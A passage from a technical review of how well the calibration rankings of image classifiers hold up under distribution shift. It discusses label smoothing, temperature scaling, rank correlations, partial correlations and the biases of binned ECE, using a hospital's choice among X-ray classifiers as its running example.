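They compared five training methods and ten ways of correcting confidence after training. One of the training methods, label smoothing, replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one:

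$$\tilde{y} = (1 - \lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Here *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, *C* is the number of classes, and λ was 0.05. Living17 has 17 classes, so the target for the correct class is about 0.953. A network that learns these targets exactly will be underconfident on any data where it is right more than 95.3% of the time.

Another training method, entropy regularisation, rewards the network for spreading its probability over several classes. Before any correction, networks trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained the ordinary way. Neither method alone did as well consistently.

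The most effective corrections for single networks used images unrelated to the task. When fitting the temperature, the researchers added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labeled each one with equal probabilities for every class. Fitting these labels requires a higher temperature. Since there is only one temperature, this also lowers the network's confidence on ordinary images. These corrections lowered ECE under shift on all the datasets, but sometimes made it much higher on familiar data.

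A more elaborate method designed for shifted data, which sets a separate temperature for each image, did no better than ordinary temperature scaling with the added textures. Once Roschewitz and colleagues accounted for whether a method used the textures, they found no significant differences between the correction methods. This fits the view that lower confidence produced most of the improvement, but they didn't report the signed gaps that would have tested it directly.

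Results for ensembles of three networks are consistent with this explanation. Scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than scaling the average, but higher ECE on familiar data for five datasets. Averaging lowers confidence, and scaling the average removes this effect on familiar data. Adding textures to the calibration images often made the ensembles worse calibrated even under shift, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too much.

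A clearer sign of the mechanism comes from an experiment that varied a single setting. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with self-distillation, in which the network learns partly from the softer predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself. The more weight the copy's predictions get, the less reason the network has to become very confident. The table gives ECE for five weights:

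| Weight of self-distillation | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.110 | 0.246 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | **0.039** | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | **0.037** | 0.124 | 0.079 |
| 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.047 | **0.103** | **0.078** |

ECE is lowest at a weight of 1.0 on ImageNet, 1.5 on the mild shift of ImageNetV2 and 2.0 on the severe shift of ImageNet-A. This matches the gap model's prediction that the more a shift raises the gap, the lower the gap should be before the shift. With increasing weight, ECE on ImageNet falls and then rises, as it would if the network went from overconfident to underconfident. A developer who chose the weight by ECE on ImageNet would pick 1.0, although 1.5 and 2.0 both had lower average ECE under shift.

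Temperature scaling then undid some of the benefit. For the version with a weight of 1.5, it reduced ECE on ImageNet from 0.047 to 0.040 but raised the average ECE under shift from 0.079 to 0.093.

The trade-off can be avoided. In the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes a training method that filters fine detail out of images so that the network relies less on cues that a shift would change. The paper reports 40% lower calibration error on shifted tissue slides with no loss of performance on familiar ones. If other groups can reproduce this result, the method would do more to slow the rise in the gap, as in model C, than to lower its starting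 point.

The Gaussian process that Lehmann and colleagues tried improved calibration under heavy cloud but worsened it on clean images, which looks like a trade-off. Accuracy stayed similar, but training took more compute.

### Why an upper bound doesn't fix the order

There is a theoretical result that seems to support choosing models by their clean calibration. Oh and colleagues derived an upper bound on calibration error under shift that includes the calibration error on clean data:

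$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + (\text{a term that shrinks with more clean data})$$

Here *h* is a two-class classifier that uses *d* features, and ε is the average squared difference between its output and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to a variance of 1, and it is small when some features nearly duplicate others. Δ is the lowest combined error on clean and shifted data that any classifier of the same type could achieve.

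The argument starts from the fact that error under shift can exceed clean error only if classifiers can disagree more on shifted data than on clean data. Measuring this disagreement would normally require shifted data, so Oh and colleagues replace it with $d/\sigma_{\min}$, which a developer can calculate from clean data alone. To do so, they assume that each feature has the same distribution on clean and shifted data, that every pair of features follows a joint normal distribution, and that calibration error is always higher under shift. The last assumption is false for the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested on corrupted images.

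The bound is also too loose to constrain any classifier. Every feature has a variance of 1, so the singular values of the matrix average 1. The smallest is therefore at most 1, and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$, which is in the hundreds for CLIP. The error on the left compares two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1, and the inequality holds however good or bad the classifier's clean calibration is. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose" and rely on experiments to support the training method it inspired.

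Even a much tighter bound wouldn't determine the order. Suppose the other terms add up to 0.20 for two models whose clean errors are 0.01 and 0.04. Their errors under shift can then be at most 0.21 and 0.24. Actual errors of 0.18 and 0.10 would satisfy both bounds but reverse the order. To guarantee the order, we would also need a lower bound on the second model's error that is above the upper bound on the first's. In practice, $\sigma_{\min}$ also differs between models, so the model with the lower clean error might even have the higher upper bound.

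In one experiment, Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data and found that calibration error under shift correlated strongly with an average of two in-distribution quantities, ECE and $1/\sigma_{\min}$. This suggests that the two together are informative, but it doesn't show how well in-distribution ECE alone would predict calibration error under shift.

Their main results allow a direct check. They compared CLIP without fine-tuning and five ways of fine-tuning it on ImageNet, including their own method, CaRot:

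| Version of CLIP | ECE on ImageNet | Average ECE on five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsum-FT | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| FLYP | 0.064 | 0.184 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.088 | 0.219 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs keep their order, which gives a tau of 0.47. Among the five fine-tuned versions, only Lipsum-FT and CaRot change places, and tau is 0.8, so the clean ranking is a fairly good guide to choosing between these fine-tuning methods.

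Most of the disagreement between the rankings comes from the version without fine-tuning, which moves from fourth place on ImageNet to first under shift. It wasn't trained on ImageNet specifically, so ImageNet is not much closer to its training data than the five shifted datasets are. Its ECE rises by only 0.017 from ImageNet to the shifted datasets, compared with 0.130 for standard fine-tuning.

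## How far the answer depends on which models are compared and on their accuracy

Removing one version of CLIP from that comparison raised tau from 0.47 to 0.8, and removing Swin-Tiny from the 16 satellite-image encoders raised it from 0.07 to 0.24. A rank correlation therefore depends a great deal on which models are compared. Studies may have reached different conclusions about calibration rankings because they ranked different kinds of models, or because accuracy varied more among the models in some studies than in others.

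### Architectures against methods

Minderer and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict with Ovadia and colleagues. They accept that when one method has better clean calibration than another, the improvement often doesn't carry over to shifted data, and that this might suggest little connection between clean and shifted calibration in general. They reply that they compared architectures, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on the same architecture. They conclude that designing models based on their in-distribution performance probably helps under shift too.

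The distinction may matter because temperature scaling sets the confidence level that best fits clean data, which makes its clean ECE low almost by design. An ensemble isn't fitted this way, so comparing the two on clean data favours temperature scaling. The scaled models that Minderer and colleagues ranked had all received the same correction, so their clean ECEs are easier to compare.

If the distinction were the whole explanation, clean rankings would hold for architectures and fail for methods. Other studies don't divide that way:

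| Study | What differs between the models | Range of clean ECE | Tau between clean and shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | seven methods on one network | 0.023–0.108 | 0.81 |
| Oh and colleagues | six versions of CLIP | 0.038–0.088 | 0.47 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 16 encoders with several architectures | 0.020–0.064 | 0.07 |

Tau is higher in the two studies with a single architecture, but it should be lower if the reply is right. The studies also differ in their shifts, and the encoder ranking is of unscaled models, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, the reply can't hold as a general rule. In the table, tau is highest where the clean ECEs are most spread out, which suggests a different rule.

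### Why near-equal models change places

A correlation usually shrinks when the set covers only a narrow part of the range, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that a model's shifted ECE is always 0.05 plus twice its clean ECE, plus a deviation of its own that doesn't show up on clean data. The table applies the same four deviations to a set of models with very different clean ECEs and to a set with similar ones:

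| Model | Deviation | Clean ECE, wide set | Shifted ECE, wide set | Clean ECE, narrow set | Shifted ECE, narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| B | −0.02 | 0.040 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| C | +0.02 | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.072 |

In the wide set, every pair keeps its order, so tau is 1. In the narrow set, three pairs keep their order and three switch, so tau is 0. Clean and shifted ECE are related in the same way in both sets, but in the narrow set the differences in clean ECE are too small to outweigh the deviations.

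With many models, the correlation between clean and shifted ECE depends on the standard deviations of clean ECE and of the deviations, as it did for starting gaps and rates. Suppose the deviations are independent of clean ECE and have a standard deviation of 0.02. If clean ECE has a standard deviation of 0.03, the correlation is 0.95, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.80 if the values are normally distributed. Tau falls to 0.50 if the standard deviation of clean ECE is 0.01, and to 0.13 if it is 0.002.

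This helps explain why a ranking can hold across a broad historical survey but not among the few models a buyer is considering. Minderer and colleagues compared models ranging from AlexNet to the best of 2021. A hospital's five X-ray classifiers are more like the narrow set, because the hospital will already have dropped any product with poor results. The choice still matters, because ECEs under shift range from 0.054 to 0.098 in the narrow set.

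Range restriction pulls a correlation towards zero, but it can't explain why the calibration ranking of model sizes reversed within most of the 2021 families. Something else must have favoured the larger models under shift.

### A search space of 39,234 architectures

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of how the set of models affects calibration rankings. It uses NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks for research on automated network design. One part contains 6,466 different wirings, each with six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations, such as a convolution or no operation. The other part takes one good wiring and varies the number of filters in five places, with eight options for each, which gives 32,768 sizes.

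Each of these 39,234 architectures comes in three versions, one for each of three datasets, making 117,702 trained networks. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a selection of 120 ImageNet classes with the pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Tao and colleagues ranked the architectures by ECE on each dataset and calculated tau between the rankings. The results for the different wirings, before temperature scaling, are:

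| Architectures kept | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,466 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 most accurate | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 most accurate | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.14 | −0.23 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the pattern that range restriction would produce. Across all the wirings, 82% of pairs have the same order on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. Among the 100 most accurate, only 56% do, which is within the range expected by chance for a set of that size. A developer would choose from these 100, where the ranking on one dataset hardly helps to predict the ranking on the other.

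Selection doesn't always have such a strong effect. Among architectures that differ only in size, tau between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 falls from 0.57 for the whole set to 0.38 for the top 100. Narrowing the set also can't explain the negative values in the middle column. A design feature may improve calibration on one task and harm it on another. For example, Tao and colleagues found that widening a network raised ECE on ImageNet16-120 from about 3% to 8% but changed it only modestly on CIFAR-10.

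They also fine-tuned 11 transformers and related networks on the three datasets. Kendall's tau between the models' calibration rankings was 0.53 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and −0.38 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120. With 11 models, values between about −0.46 and 0.46 are compatible with unrelated rankings, so the negative value may be due to chance.

Tao and colleagues conclude that an architecture's calibration doesn't generalise well to other datasets, and that researchers can't rely on results from one dataset to choose an architecture for another. That conclusion is fair for CIFAR-10, but too strong for the other two datasets if the choice is among all 6,466 architectures.

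The study doesn't test distribution shift, because it trained each architecture separately on each dataset. An architecture's ranks on two datasets therefore belong to two different trained networks, whereas Minderer and colleagues kept each trained network and changed only the test images. The low taus don't contradict the 2021 result, but they are evidence against reading it broadly to mean that a well-calibrated architecture will be well calibrated wherever it is used. A hospital that trains its own X-ray classifier can't assume that the best-calibrated architecture on ImageNet will also be the best calibrated on X-rays.

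### Calibration error rises with classification error

The accuracy of the models matters in a more direct way. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \text{conf} - \text{acc} \;\le\; 1 - \text{acc} = \text{error}$$

An overconfident model that is wrong 10% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.10, while one that is wrong 60% of the time can have an ECE as high as 0.60. Since most models become overconfident under a strong shift, those that keep their accuracy have a lower maximum ECE.

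Minderer and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between ECE and classification error in every family, across models and shifted datasets. They expected some correlation because random noise in a model's predictions would raise both. For some families, a power law fitted the relationship well:

$$\text{ECE} = a \times \text{error}^{\,k}$$

Here *a* sets the overall level of calibration error, and *k* sets how steeply it rises with the error rate. If *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, for example, an error rate of 0.25 gives an ECE of 0.0125, and an error rate of 0.50 gives 0.05. Doubling the error rate multiplies ECE by $2^k$, which is 4 in this example.

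If the law held exactly, with the same *a* and *k* for every model in a family, then on every dataset ranking the models by ECE would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A stable accuracy ranking would then guarantee a stable calibration ranking.

On clean ImageNet, however, the largest ViT had a lower error rate than a much smaller one but a higher ECE, where the law predicts a lower ECE. The law describes how a family's ECE rises as the data get harder, and it can do that well even if it misranks the models on any one dataset.

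Minderer and colleagues give ResNeXt-WSL as an example of a family that fits the law well. It is also the only family in their study whose larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated on clean images. The law may therefore fit best where models already rank in the same order by accuracy and by calibration.

The fitted curve also depends on the type of shift. At an error rate of 50%, the curve for ViT is at least twice as high on the other test sets as on corrupted images. So *a* and *k* aren't fixed for a model family, and published values can't simply be applied to new data.

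Tao and colleagues found that, even on clean data, the link between accuracy and calibration depends on which models are compared. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures on CIFAR-10, more accurate networks tended to be better calibrated, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.49. The correlation was 0.05 among the top 5,000 and −0.04 among all 6,466.

Here, narrowing the set strengthened the relationship, likely because the best networks all have very high confidence. When the researchers searched for accurate networks, one method reached an accuracy of 93.9% with an ECE of 4.2%, which implies a mean confidence of about 98% if all the miscalibration is overconfidence. If every network has that mean confidence and is miscalibrated in the same way, ECE equals 98% minus accuracy, so ranking the networks by accuracy or by ECE gives the same order. Weak networks vary much more in confidence,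 so their accuracy is a poor guide to their calibration.

### When accuracy carries the ranking

If accuracy rankings hold under shift and ECE depends on error, a ranking by clean ECE can appear to hold only because the accuracy ranking does. Models with low clean ECE might also tend to have low clean error. Low clean error predicts low error under shift, which keeps shifted ECE low. Clean ECE would then predict shifted ECE but add nothing to a prediction based on clean accuracy.

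Miller and colleagues found that accuracy rankings often hold under shift across a wide range of models and datasets. But Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse under shift. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Where the accuracy ranking reverses, a calibration ranking that depends on accuracy should become unreliable too.

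The partial correlation separates the two possibilities. Write *x* for clean ECE, *y* for shifted ECE and *z* for clean classification error. Fit a straight line that predicts *x* from *z* and another that predicts *y* from *z*, then correlate what the lines leave unexplained. The result is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between clean and shifted ECE, 0.6 between clean ECE and error, and 0.7 between shifted ECE and error. Then

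$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.49)}} = \frac{0.08}{0.571} = 0.14$$

In this example, clean ECE would be almost useless for predicting how models with the same clean error rank on calibration under shift, even though a correlation of 0.5 looks like fair evidence that calibration rankings transfer.

Adjusting for accuracy can also turn a negative correlation between clean and shifted ECE positive. Within most of the 2021 families, larger models had lower error but slightly higher clean ECE, so clean ECE and error were negatively related. In an invented example, the correlations are −0.6 for clean ECE with error, 0.7 for shifted ECE with error, and −0.3 for clean with shifted ECE. The partial correlation between clean and shifted ECE, controlling for error, is then (−0.3 + 0.42)/0.571 = 0.21. Models with lower clean ECE would tend to have higher shifted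 ECE overall, but lower shifted ECE when compared with models of equal accuracy. Differences in accuracy could therefore explain the reversal within families.

Whether to hold clean or shifted error fixed depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer knows a model's clean error but not its shifted error, so adjusting for clean error shows whether clean ECE gives the buyer any further help in choosing a model. A researcher who wants to know whether calibration is stable independently of accuracy might hold shifted error fixed instead, because a model's accuracy under shift directly affects its ECE under shift.

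The taus that Tao and colleagues report make it possible to try the formula on real networks, though for a slightly different question. They compared clean ECE with accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Among the 1,000 most accurate wirings, tau between clean calibration and accuracy under simulated snow was 0.53. Clean accuracy had a tau of 0.49 with clean calibration and 0.89 with accuracy under snow. Kendall's tau has a partial version with the same formula, which gives

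$$\frac{0.53 - 0.49 \times 0.89}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49^2)(1 - 0.89^2)}} \approx 0.24$$

For frost, glass blur and two kinds of noise, the same calculation reduces values of about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.27. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent link between clean calibration and robustness. The study reports no ECE on the corrupted images, so it can't show whether a link between clean and shifted calibration would shrink as much.

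### A hundred pretrained models

Naganuma and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration under shift of 100 pretrained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and VLCS, and ran a further test on tissue slides from five hospitals. For each dataset, they kept one domain out of training, such as the artworks in PACS, and used it as the shifted test set. They chose the learning rate and other settings using the remaining domains, as a developer without shifted data would have to.

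The choice of pretrained model strongly affected accuracy. On Office-Home, the best training algorithm for a ResNet-50 in an earlier benchmark reached 64.7% accuracy in the shifted domain, while ordinary training of a large ViT reached 87.4%. In-distribution and shifted accuracy were highly correlated once in-distribution accuracy was high enough.

In the held-out domain, ECE fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the error rate also fell as model size increased. Larger pretraining datasets improved both. The largest models were generally the most accurate and the best calibrated under shift.

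This supports using a large pretrained model, but not using clean ECE to choose it. The main results relate ECE in the held-out domain to accuracy there, model size and pretraining data, but not to ECE in the training domains, so they don't show whether the in-distribution calibration ranking held. Size also improved both accuracy and calibration, so the trends alone don't show whether larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of equal accuracy.

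VGG, an older convolutional design, and MLP-Mixer didn't follow this pattern. MLP-Mixer was one of the two best-calibrated families in the 2021 comparison, but the versions tested there were pretrained on at least 300 million images, while Naganuma and colleagues mostly relied on ImageNet collections, the largest of which have about 14 million. EfficientNets were less accurate under shift than their ImageNet accuracy suggested, and fine-tuned EfficientNets were also worse calibrated under shift.

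Stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, improved calibration but could lower accuracy when the shifted images looked very different from the training images. If two models differ only in this setting, the more accurate one could therefore be worse calibrated.

Naganuma and colleagues advise comparing ECE mainly among accurate models, because a model that guesses at random or has failed to learn can still have a low ECE. This advice is sensible, but it leaves fewer models to compare. In tests by Tao and colleagues, restricting the comparison to accurate models strengthened the link between accuracy and calibration and weakened the agreement between calibration rankings on different datasets.

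### What remains at equal accuracy

Three of the largest studies come close to testing whether calibration carries over to shifted data independently of accuracy, but none tests this directly. Wenzel and colleagues controlled for error on clean data when predicting error under shift, but not when predicting ECE under shift. Naganuma and colleagues plotted ECE under shift against accuracy under shift. Minderer and colleagues controlled for classification error in two other measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood.

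To adjust for accuracy, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting each measure from classification error and compared the models' residuals. The relationships between families were largely similar to those for ECE, which is some evidence that accuracy doesn't explain all the differences. But they didn't correlate the residuals on clean images with those on shifted images.

Their ECE results allow a rough comparison of families at equal accuracy. On clean ImageNet after temperature scaling, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL models tended to be worse. The fitted curves for corrupted images at 50% error give:

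| Family | Compared with BiT on clean images, at equal accuracy | ECE on corrupted images at 50% error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | better calibrated | about 0.05 |
| BiT | – | about 0.09 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | worse calibrated | about 0.09 |
| SimCLR | worse calibrated | about 0.05 |

When models of roughly equal accuracy are compared, ViT is still better calibrated than BiT under corruption, so accuracy can't be the only reason for its good calibration. SimCLR goes from worse than BiT to better, and ResNeXt-WSL goes from worse to equal. The order of these families is therefore less stable than the overall plots suggest.

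However, model families with equal error can be under different degrees of shift. A more accurate family reaches 50% error only under stronger corruption, so at that point ViT is probably classifying harder images than SimCLR.

Even when two versions of a network have identical accuracy, which one is better calibrated can depend on the shift. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged, improved calibration on corrupted images but not on shifted advertising records.

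This suggests another interpretation of the reply by Minderer and colleagues. Their architectures varied widely in accuracy, whereas many of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues compared change accuracy little or not at all. If much of the stability in calibration rankings comes from accuracy, rankings of architectures should be more stable than rankings of methods. Wenzel and colleagues found poor transfer, which is consistent with this because accuracy and calibration were linked only on clean data in their tests.

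A direct test would need about 200 independent models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.14 from zero. With 24, the number of models in the main 2021 comparison, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, even if all 24 were independent. Models in the same family aren't independent, so a real test would need more than 200.

Minderer and colleagues have published calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families on 79 datasets. Anyone could use them to calculate the partial correlation between clean and shifted calibration, controlling for accuracy, for each shifted dataset, both across all models and within each family. The results could confirm or rule out a strong link, but they would probably not settle whether a weak one exists.

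A simpler check for the hospital is to compare only classifiers with similar accuracy. If one of the five is clearly more accurate than the rest, its higher accuracy is probably a better reason to choose it than a small lead in clean ECE. If all five are about equally accurate, the hospital can't use accuracy to choose between them, and the evidence that their clean ECE ranking will hold is weakest in this case.

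## How far the answer depends on how calibration error is measured

If the hospital's five classifiers are about equally accurate, their ECEs on the developers' scans may differ by only one or two percentage points. ECE is an estimate from a limited number of images, and its error can be as large as those differences. The choice of measure can then determine which classifier looks best calibrated and whether the ranking seems to hold under shift.

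### The two biases of binned ECE

Binning hides some miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.82 and 100 with a confidence of 0.98, and the model is right 90% of the time in both groups. It is underconfident by 0.08 in the first group and overconfident by 0.08 in the second. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so it adds nothing to ECE.

Small bins have the opposite effect. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a bin will differ a little from its confidence by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so chance differences in either direction raise it. If the true accuracy in a bin is 0.80, the average chance difference is about 0.016 with 400 images and 0.037 with 75. Minderer and colleagues used these bin sizes for clean ImageNet and ImageNet-A, respectively.

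The upward bias is largest when there is little miscalibration to find. For a bin of 400 images with a true accuracy of 0.80, and chance errors that follow a normal distribution, the average results would be:

| True difference between confidence and accuracy | Average measured difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 |

The first two bins look almost the same, while the measurement for the third is about right. Most models have low calibration error on clean data and higher error under shift, so this bias generally distorts the clean ranking more than the shifted one.

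Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten trained image networks, treated the curves as the truth, and drew artificial test sets from them. They could then compare each estimate with the true calibration error. For every estimator they tried, the bias grew as the true error shrank. In another simulation, reliably detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably.

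### When the number of bins reverses the order

The upward bias also depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derive it for a version of ECE that squares the difference in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. The bias in bin *i* is

$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl[\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i) + \text{var}_i\Bigr]$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $\alpha_i$ is the model's accuracy there. $\delta_i$ is how much higher its mean confidence is on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, and $\text{var}_i$ is the variance of its confidence. In a narrow bin, $\delta_i$ and $\text{var}_i$ are close to zero, so the bias is about $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)/n_i$. With 400 predictions in the bin, the bias is about 0.0006 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.0002 at 90%. Doubling the number of equally filled bins halves $n_i$ and so doubles the bias.

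Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse a calibration ranking. They compared BiT networks that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining, all on the same ImageNet images. After temperature scaling, ECE had an almost linear relationship with classification error, and the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell as error increased. Adding bins raises ECE most for the less accurate networks, so they can go from ranking as better calibrated than the more accurate networks to ranking as worse.

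The upward bias in ECE is unlikely to explain the earlier finding that larger BiT models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption. The bias inflates the larger models' ECE less, because they are more accurate, yet their ECE on clean images was still higher with 100 bins. Removing the bias would probably widen that difference. With enough bins, however, the larger models would have looked better calibrated on clean images too, and there would have been no reversal under corruption.

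The bias can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. If the bias raises the ECE of the less accurate models on both clean and shifted images, and the accuracy ranking is the same on both, some of the agreement between the two ECE rankings will come from the bias.

### How noise lowers rank transfer

Random error, unlike this bias, usually makes rankings look less stable. It adds to the variance of the clean and shifted measurements but, if the errors are independent, not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is therefore

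$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{clean}}\,R_{\text{shifted}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The reliability *R* of a measurement is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.005 for the models' true clean ECEs and 0.004 for the measurement error. The reliability is then 0.000025/0.000041 = 0.61. Even if the true correlation were 1 and the shifted measurement were exact, the observed correlation would be about √0.61 = 0.78. If the values are normally distributed, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.57.

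Errors of this size are common. An accuracy of 0.85 on 1,000 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} = 0.011$$

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, and the standard error of its ECE is about the same as that of its accuracy. For two such models tested on different images, the standard error of the difference in ECE is about 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that one is better calibrated. Testing both on the same images reduces this error, because an unusually hard set of images lowers the accuracy of both.

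Lehmann and colleagues averaged ECE over four test sets, which reduces the standard error for each encoder to roughly 0.005. Eight of their 16 encoders had clean ECEs within 0.010 of each other. For example, if the true spread among those eight is 0.003, the reliability is 0.26, and a perfect correlation would be measured as about 0.5.

But noise can't explain most of the reshuffling among all 16 encoders. The eight close encoders make up 28 of the 120 pairs. If the order of those 28 were random and the other pairs kept their order, tau would still average 0.77, but the observed tau between clean images and moderate cloud was 0.07. The formula gives a similar answer. A tau of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. For the true correlation to be as high as 0.5, the clean ECEs would need a reliability of only about 0.05, which is implausible given that they range from 0.020 to 0.064.

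So noise is a serious problem when choosing among closely matched models, but it is a weak argument for trusting rankings on clean data in general. With larger test sets, tau for these encoders would probably be somewhat higher, but not close to 1.

### Temperature scaling before the comparison

Temperature scaling removes average overconfidence or underconfidence on clean data, so a ranking of scaled models reflects the remaining differences. Minderer and colleagues show how much this can matter by training EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing, which makes a network less confident.

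Before scaling, the networks with the lowest ECE on corrupted ImageNet had been trained with label smoothing, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. For the same networks and images, whether the best choice changes with the shift therefore depends on whether ECE is measured before or after scaling.

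Minderer and colleagues conclude that label smoothing only biases confidence to suit a certain amount of shift, and that developers should train without it and scale the model's confidences afterwards. This is a good reason to compare scaled models when studying how architecture affects calibration. But a hospital that can't adjust a classifier's confidences still needs the unscaled ranking, because its doctors will see the unscaled confidences.

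### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Lehmann and colleagues computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, which divide the range of confidence into equal parts. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, so the two sets of ECE values aren't directly comparable.

Many networks give most of their answers a confidence close to 1. With 15 equal-width bins, every confidence above 0.933 goes into the same bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel, while some lower bins are almost empty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins.

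Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of equal-mass bins. Accuracy should rise with confidence, so they start with two bins and add more until a bin has lower accuracy than the one below it, then use the last number before that happened. They tested the rule by using it to choose among three ways of correcting the confidence of each of ten networks. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for three networks, about as many as random choice would, while choosing with the new rule gave it for seven. They had to estimate the best method from fitted curves, and ten networks is a small sample, but this is a direct example of the measure changing the ranking.

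Minderer and colleagues found smaller effects when they repeated their main comparisons with different numbers and types of bins. The relationships between model families stayed largely the same, although some BiT models changed rank on ImageNetV2. The differences between families seem too large for the choice of bins to reverse, but that choice may reorder models within a family.

Papers can now routinely report several measures of calibration error. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026), for example, reports ECE with 15 equal-width bins and with 15 equal-mass bins, a version of ECE averaged over all classes, and a breakdown of the Brier score.

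### Brier score and log-likelihood

The Brier score and log-likelihood need no bins. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. But they measure more than calibration. Treat each answer as simply right or wrong, and let *Z* be the model's confidence, *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *q* be how often the model is right at that confidence. Then

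$$E\bigl[(Z-Y)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(Z-q)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which is low when the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model with a better Brier score may therefore be worse calibrated.

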